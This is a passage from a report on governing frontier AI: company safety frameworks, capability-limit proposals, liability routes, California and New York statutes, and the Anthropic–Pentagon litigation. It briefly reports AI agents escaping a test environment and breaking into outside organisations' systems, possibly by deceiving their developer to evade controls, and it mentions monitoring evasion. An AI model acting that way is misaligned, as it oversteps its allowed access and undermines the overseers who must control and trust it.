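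Anthropic's policy does not require the company to act when a reviewer disagrees. Outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, which Rosenbacke and colleagues observe is true of most laboratories. METR's scrutiny still counts as accountability in Bovens's sense because it can lead to bad publicity, but that is a mild consequence for a company whose customers mostly care whether the product works.

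### A proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. A company can therefore pause its own work, at least briefly, but Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

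They suggest perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives probability *p* to each token that comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

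Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Under his plan, each developer would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises may also carry less legal risk than a joint agreement, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate American antitrust law.

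In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. Under the four-part test, the proposal offers some information and the outline of a standard.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

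Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the stronger model.

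Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer could get under the limit by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. For instance, it might train less on the kind of text the measurement uses and more on the work its customers pay for. An agreed test and an inspector could make this harder, but the proposal provides for neither.

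Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would track other things as well as loss, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but anyone can check his objection about missed progress by comparing the performance of the models he names. His own measures would be harder to fake but harder to agree on, since METR and Anthropic already disagree about whether one company's models have crossed its own threshold.

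### What companies can do that governments cannot

Companies can change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the EU was postponing duties for high-risk AI it had first proposed in 2021. Companies also know where to look for problems in their own systems. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its agents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. A regulator could not have made that search without the company's records.

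Companies' rules also apply across borders, so a safeguard that Anthropic builds into Claude in San Francisco protects people in Manchester and Lyon. They can also cover models that never go on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules on frontier AI leave gaps when a company uses a model only internally, where a regulator may not know that it exists.

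But the people who apply these rules have strong reasons to find that a model is safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs to keep selling better models, and the chief executive who must raise the money also signs the Risk Report. Speed is also a drawback, because a company that can tighten its standard in a week can loosen it just as fast. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

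As a modest first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish who can stop a system, how long they have had that power, whether anyone has ever used or tested it, and how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. This would not reveal a model's capabilities to competitors or require anyone to slow down. It also would not give victims any new remedy. The frameworks aim to prevent catastrophes, and no parent, tenant or job applicant can claim anything under them.

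### Would companies have written these rules anyway?

There is little sign that judicial restraint produced the safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy four months after the Supreme Court declined to rule on Section 230 in *Gonzalez*, a case about video recommendations, but the company was worried about weapons and AI escaping human control. Researchers at METR and elsewhere had also been pressing developers to adopt such policies, partly to make them prepare safeguards in time. A bolder ruling in *Gonzalez* would hardly have changed those worries or that pressure.

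Governments did more to bring about these rules, because they asked companies for commitments. The White House collected commitments in July 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Governments could also have required the same documents by law. Some companies might still have written them unprompted, as Anthropic did, but xAI's missed deadline suggests that others needed a push. Companies may also write rules to head off stricter laws, in which case the threat of legislation matters more than its absence.

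Legislative inaction is more clearly connected to the weakening of the frameworks. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise because nothing bound its competitors, and it writes that, ideally, third parties would judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. A law covering every frontier developer would have removed much of Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise.

Software companies were writing usage policies and liability caps long before chatbots, so these terms need no such explanation. Arbitration clauses are common because American courts enforce them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode a California rule against clauses that barred consumers from bringing class actions. The broad ruling strengthened companies' power to keep disputes out of court.

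Undecided cases probably matter most in insurance. Insurers set prices by estimating how often their customers will have to pay and how much. Until an appeals court decides whether a chatbot is a product, or whether its maker owes a duty to a stranger whom a user attacks, insurers have to guess at both. Excluding AI from their policies is cheaper, but it removes the only private rule-maker that would lose money if its rules were wrong.

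## How do company rules become legal duties?

Nobody can sue a developer just for breaking its own safety framework, because the framework is not a contract with the public. It can still have legal effect in other ways. A jury may treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a state may treat it as an advertising claim. A statute may require the developer to follow it, or a customer may write it into a contract. These routes protect different people, and a developer can avoid some of them by promising less.

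### Negligence and the tugboats

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had missed the forecasts because their radios were broken. Tug owners rarely supplied radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed the trade's usual practice.

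In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice. But he would not let an industry set its own legal standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Radios were cheap, and working ones would have kept the tugs in port.

Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can reject it. If every frontier developer skipped a cheap test that would have revealed a danger, a jury could find all of them careless. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks would help a plaintiff argue that the whole industry falls short of reasonable care.

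### A company's own framework as evidence

A framework is useful to a plaintiff because it shows what the developer knew. A developer that named a danger in its framework can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and if it also planned a test for that danger, it will struggle to argue that testing was impractical. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns companies that plaintiffs may also present a company's statements about best practice as duties it set itself and then failed to meet. The Raines use a similar argument when they accuse Sam Altman of bypassing OpenAI's safety procedures.

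American courts limit the last of these uses. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in an Indiana store, and the trial judge told the jurors they could treat the store's manual as evidence of the care it owed her. The Indiana Supreme Court found the instruction wrong because a company may ask more of its staff than the law does. The jury had to decide what an ordinarily careful store would have done.

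The court wanted companies to be able to follow best practice without turning it into a legal minimum. A developer that promises twelve tests and runs eleven creates written evidence against itself, which a rival can avoid by promising none, so lawyers may advise developers to promise less. Och instead advises companies to keep their AI policies, but to make them realistic and be able to show that staff follow them. There is little public evidence so far that fear of lawsuits has weakened the frameworks, and Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its main commitment. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff can also use other developers' frameworks to show what a developer that promised nothing should have done, which makes silence less attractive.

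Legislators could directly reward developers that follow good rules. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Californian proposal, SB 813, that would have shielded developers from liability claims if they met standards set by third parties. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer systems. A shield would make that more likely, because a developer could use the right paperwork to defeat a claim by someone its model had harmed.

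Even with a framework as evidence, a plaintiff may fail to prove causation. Och expects causation to be the hardest part, because models change, their answers vary, and someone usually acts on an answer before an injury occurs.

### Safety promises as advertising

Consumer protection law requires plaintiffs to prove less. A state that alleges deception does not have to identify a victim or show what a careful developer would have done.

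Privacy policies became enforceable when the FTC began accusing companies of breaking promises that no statute had required them to make. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of sharing users' details contrary to its own statements, and the company settled. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after similar accusations, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

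On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia applied the same idea to OpenAI. Each sued in a court of their own state, though Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight shared lawyers and that long passages of their complaints were identical. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, takes Arizona's claims as a guide to the rest. The state accuses OpenAI of:

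- making false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings;
- hiding features, such as flattery and a human-like manner, that make users dependent;
- designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks;
- offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting break-ins from consumers.

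Only some of these claims depend on a promise. The claim about test environments comes closest to treating a safety framework as advertising. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents, and Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance and defective design.

The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A broken pledge is weaker evidence than a false statement of fact, because a company may change its plans in good faith. The states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it.

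According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate that version. If so, OpenAI has a better argument against an order to change the product, but not against penalties for what it said earlier. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

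The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards. Texas sued on 23 October. It wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert whose approval OpenAI would need for new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). Appointing that expert would create the kind of approval system for one company that Senator Schiff's bill proposes for the industry. It is doubtful whether a law against deceptive selling supports such a broad order.

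These suits are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The states' experience with Meta suggests that a settlement is likely. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over teenagers and social media by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement did not bind Meta's competitors.

The EU has a more direct rule. Under a 2005 directive, a trader misleads consumers if it says that it is bound by a code of conduct, breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in the code, and is likely to influence a purchase by doing so. The rule would fit a code signed by several developers better than one company's framework. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. In all three jurisdictions, a developer that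 says little about safety makes few claims that could be found misleading.

### California's SB 53

A statute can make the promise itself compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
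- follow that framework;
- publish a report with each new frontier model;
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days;
- send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use.

Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it breached only its own policy. A large developer that did the same today could be breaking Californian law.

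Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, legislators softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempting misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it probably counts as a critical safety incident only if OpenAI's agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

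In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it thought this one could not. A court would not have to accept OpenAI's interpretation of the rule it had written, but no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

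California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of ignoring its own internal policies. But the title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She addressed this by copying much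 of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York is stricter in other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, can write further rules. That office and the attorney general will share enforcement.

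### Contracts and public purchasing

A customer with enough bargaining power can use a contract to make a developer's rules binding, without waiting for a legislature. A hospital buying a chatbot might require the developer to follow its own published framework, report serious incidents within three days and let an auditor check that it does both. If the developer breaks these terms, the hospital can sue without proving carelessness.

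If a hospital's contract requires an AI developer to follow the developer's framework "as amended from time to time", the developer can change its own obligations, so the contract should name a particular version. If the developer breaches the contract, damages cover only the hospital's own loss, up to any cap, and the hospital may prefer a discount to a lawsuit. English law lets the parties give outsiders, such as the hospital's patients, a right to enforce a term, but commercial contracts usually exclude that right.

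Public bodies have more power over suppliers because they buy so much and can reuse the same contract terms. In March 2025 a group supported by the European Commission published model clauses that public buyers can use to impose duties like those of the AI Act on their suppliers. A city council can therefore ask for risk management and human oversight before the Act's postponed duties take effect.

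In the United States, a company that lies to the federal government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Brian Markus, a former manager at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its compliance with the cybersecurity terms of federal contracts. It settled for $9 million in 2022, and he received $2.61 million. The lie must matter to the government's decision to pay, so a company would probably not be liable for breaking a safety promise that officials had ignored.

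### One skipped test

Suppose Tarn, a Californian developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, promises in its framework that staff will test every new model for the ability to break into computer networks. Tarn skips the test to beat a rival to market, then claims in the report it publishes with the model that it followed the framework. Three months later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a clinic's computers in Ohio, and a patient suffers lasting harm because doctors cannot see her records.

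| Route | Who could act | What they would have to show | What they could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The patient, and perhaps the clinic | A duty to strangers, careless testing, and that the test would have prevented the harm | Damages |
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general, and customers in many states | A false claim that mattered to consumers | Penalties, refunds, a court order |
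| SB 53 | California's attorney general | That Tarn did not follow its framework, or misled the public about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general or the new office | A breach of the equivalent duty in New York | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Ordinary contract | A customer that negotiated a clause | A breach of the clause | An end to the contract, and damages up to the cap |
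| Federal contract | The government, or an insider on its behalf | A false claim that mattered to payment | Three times the government's loss |

The patient has the worst injury, but her case would be the hardest to win. She would have to prove that the test would have exposed the danger, that Tarn would then have added a safeguard, and that the criminal could not have done the same thing with another model. Tarn would also argue that it had no duty to protect a stranger from a crime, as OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case. The clinic might recover less than the patient because its loss is purely financial.

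California's case is much easier because it does not depend on the attack. If a court counted the skipped test and the false report as two violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million, or 0.1 per cent of Tarn's revenue. Penalties under consumer law could be far higher. If Tarn had 100,000 subscribers in Texas and a court treated each as a separate violation at $10,000, the theoretical maximum would be $1 billion. Few courts would impose a penalty near that amount, and Tarn would argue that hardly any subscribers had read its report.

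The state would also have to find out what happened. Tarn might never have to report the attack, which probably would not count as a critical safety incident because the harm is far below the catastrophic level. An employee would be the most likely person to report it. SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and it lets them sue an employer that retaliates. Legislators removed contractors from that protection, so a tester from an outside firm would take a greater risk by reporting.

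If the clinic had been in Leeds, the patient could sue in negligence, but no British authority could penalise Tarn simply for departing from its own framework. In the EU, the Commission could question Tarn about the omission and, if Tarn had signed the EU's code of practice, compare its conduct with the code.

### How much of the law does the firm write?

Tarn could have avoided much of this by changing its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer do that, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Tarn had deleted the hacking test, California could not have penalised it for skipping the test, and its report would have been true. A customer whose contract named the old version would still have a claim. The patient would too, because her case depends on what a careful developer would have done.

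California and New York decide which subjects a framework must address, what counts as a catastrophe, which incidents a developer must report and how quickly. The developer chooses the tests, the level of danger at which it acts and the safeguards it adds. Both legislatures had earlier passed bills with a standard that developers would not set themselves. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul.

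Consumer law also largely lets a developer decide what it promises, apart from the vaguer ban on unfair practices. A customer can insist on stricter terms in its contract, but only for itself. Negligence is the only route by which a court could set a standard for a frontier developer that had promised nothing, and no jury has yet set one. New York's office may do so sooner if it uses its rule-making power to specify which tests a framework must include. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes that power as broad, but its limits won't be clear until the office writes a rule and a developer challenges it.

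## What happens when a company's rules conflict with the government?

In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive computer systems. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington, and the two courts reached opposite results.

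The restrictions came from Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers. They mattered because Congress had set no specific limits on either use. It had not banned lethal autonomous weapons, and the main surveillance laws are older than software that can search and combine data about millions of people. The department could not change the usage policy alone, as it can its own directive calling for human judgment over the use of force.

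### The two exclusions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their version of the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department was content with these terms for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

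In the autumn of 2025 the US Department of War asked Anthropic for a new contract term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made such a term compulsory in the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and targeting. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the company's reasons in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic thought that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets.

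The objection to autonomous weapons is like a crane maker's warning about how much its crane can lift, which few buyers would resent. The objection to surveillance is partly a judgment about what a government should be allowed to do, so officials who thought the law already answered that question had more reason to resent it.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that the department needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

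The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have forced an airline that flies soldiers to cancel its Claude subscription.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. As Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains, Anthropic received two letters the next day, each relying on a different statute. Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security, covers the risk that "any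 person" may do similar things "or otherwise manipulate" government technology. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under Section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March.

Each court first had to decide whether the government could carry out its measures during the case. American judges ask whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot later repair, how much a pause would hurt the other side, and what the public interest requires.

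Lin thought Anthropic was likely to win. On 26 March she granted an injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation, which together looked to her like "classic First Amendment retaliation". She left the department free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the three judges wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they would not yet decide which side was likely to win, so they compared the harms. Anthropic, a single company, faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would have meant "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The judges added that they did not lightly override the department's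 judgments on national security.

In the April order, the judges temporarily deferred to the executive, letting its judgment stand without examining whether it was lawful or endorsing the government's reading of the statute. No judge recorded a dissent, although one of the three, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later sided with Anthropic. The judges brought the hearing forward to 19 May but did not rule until 25 September, more than three weeks after the department's deadline for removing Claude from its systems.

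According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the two orders together meant that Anthropic could not work on defence contracts and defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Other agencies could keep using Claude, and so could contractors in the rest of their business.

### Lin's ruling in August

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on nearly all of Anthropic's claims. She found that the government had broken the law in three ways.

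The first was retaliation. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without them. The whole official justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael came close to admitting retaliation when he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the department had accepted the two exclusions for about two years, and that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that a deal was "very close".

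The second was the lack of a hearing. The constitutional right to due process usually requires the government to give notice before it takes away an important interest, unless the matter is urgent. Notice would have been useful here, because Michael's memo rested largely on a mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government dropped the point and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model.

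In her third finding, Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, without discussing any. The government conceded that he had no legal authority for the boycott.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but thought that even the greatest deference could not justify upholding a designation without evidence that sabotage was likely. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown which limit he had broken. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

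### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it had refused requests from government users more than once. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the usage policy covered an operation overseas.

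Lin had considered some of the same evidence and found it weak. The refusals she examined involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. In the overseas dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. These incidents are little evidence of a plan to sabotage anything, but they are better evidence that a commander might not know in advance what Claude would do.

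Katsas and Rao needed to find only the second kind of risk, because of how they read the statute. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. The majority decided for itself what the statute meant, but gave "more deference" to the department's assessments of national security.

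Henderson, in dissent, thought the act was aimed at "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. She warned that under the majority's reading any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms that the department finds unreasonably restrictive. That reading would seem to cover a company that sells the army mapping software under a licence that forbids using it to track journalists, if the software blocks such searches. The act also requires an agency head to conclude in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would reasonably do, but a court that defers on those conclusions makes them easier to reach.

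The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but rejected the claim that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, which relies on the order of events. The department hired Anthropic while the company was campaigning for limits on AI, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article on the subject in January. It acted only when he refused the contract term. In the majority's view, Hegseth's insults did not change this conclusion. Henderson did not decide the speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

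| | San Francisco (Lin) | Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Government action under review | The president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation |
| Interim ruling | Injunction, 26 March | No suspension, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the statute targets covert acts by an adversary | Yes, because the statute does not require a bad motive |
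| Did speech cause the government's action? | Yes | No, the refusal of a contract term did |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no warning | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their results suggest, because Section 4713, which refers to "any person", is broader on its face than Section 3252, which refers to "an adversary". Their findings on speech are harder to reconcile. The order of events supports the majority on why the department stopped buying Claude, and the department might well have stopped even if Amodei had refused in private. But the order of events does not explain why the Treasury and the housing finance regulator had to stop as well, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business. Retaliation better explains those measures, which the D.C.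 Circuit was not reviewing.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's argument does not depend on Anthropic being disloyal. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that writes the law, but they do not choose Anthropic's directors. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, posted that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, put the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports the administration. He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created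 when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Michael stated in a declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. No officer would want to wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, described this requirement as "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes Katsas as saying at the same hearing that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today", so the department's trust has to extend to models that nobody has tested yet.

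These are good reasons not to buy Claude, but weaker reasons for a public label that suggests sabotage, and much weaker ones for a boycott. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to one of them. The government replied that declining to buy Claude would not keep it out of subcontractors' work. That is a real difficulty, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules also deal with risky subcontractors.

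Anthropic's side of the argument is that sellers routinely set conditions on what they sell, as software companies do in every licence, that a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere, and that a developer knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. On this view, if the government may treat a refusal as a threat, companies will stop refusing. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in Washington.

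This argument protects the company's freedom better than it protects the public. Nobody outside Anthropic can make it keep its restrictions. In the month it refused Hegseth's terms, Anthropic dropped the main commitment in its own safety policy because competitors were not bound by it. Relying on suppliers' consciences would protect the public only if every capable supplier had one, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

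### What the rulings settle

Both courts accept that Anthropic's campaigning is protected speech, so the government may not exclude the company as a supplier because of it. They also accept that the department can choose another supplier. The government no longer claims any legal authority for the boycott. Together, these points give a company that refuses a military contract some protection against punishment in the rest of its business.

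A company's own rules give it little protection in defence procurement. The department needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, and for now it has one. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and no decision on the petition had become public by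 early December. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

No judge in either case decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without a human decision, because neither side asked. The D.C. Circuit majority came closest when it treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's responsibility. Its reading of Section 4713 could affect many other suppliers, so the ruling was not narrow, but it left decisions about how the military uses AI to the executive.

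Even if Anthropic had won in every court, its usage policy would have done little to make the department accountable to ordinary Americans. The policy set a standard, but Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, has no technical means of enforcing the policy, and would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or from the department itself. Anyone the department wrongly watched would have had no rights under the contract. A statute could give that person a claim, and it would bind the department whichever supplier it used, because a use Congress had banned would no longer be among the "lawful uses" the department demands.

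## Who can oversee frontier systems today?

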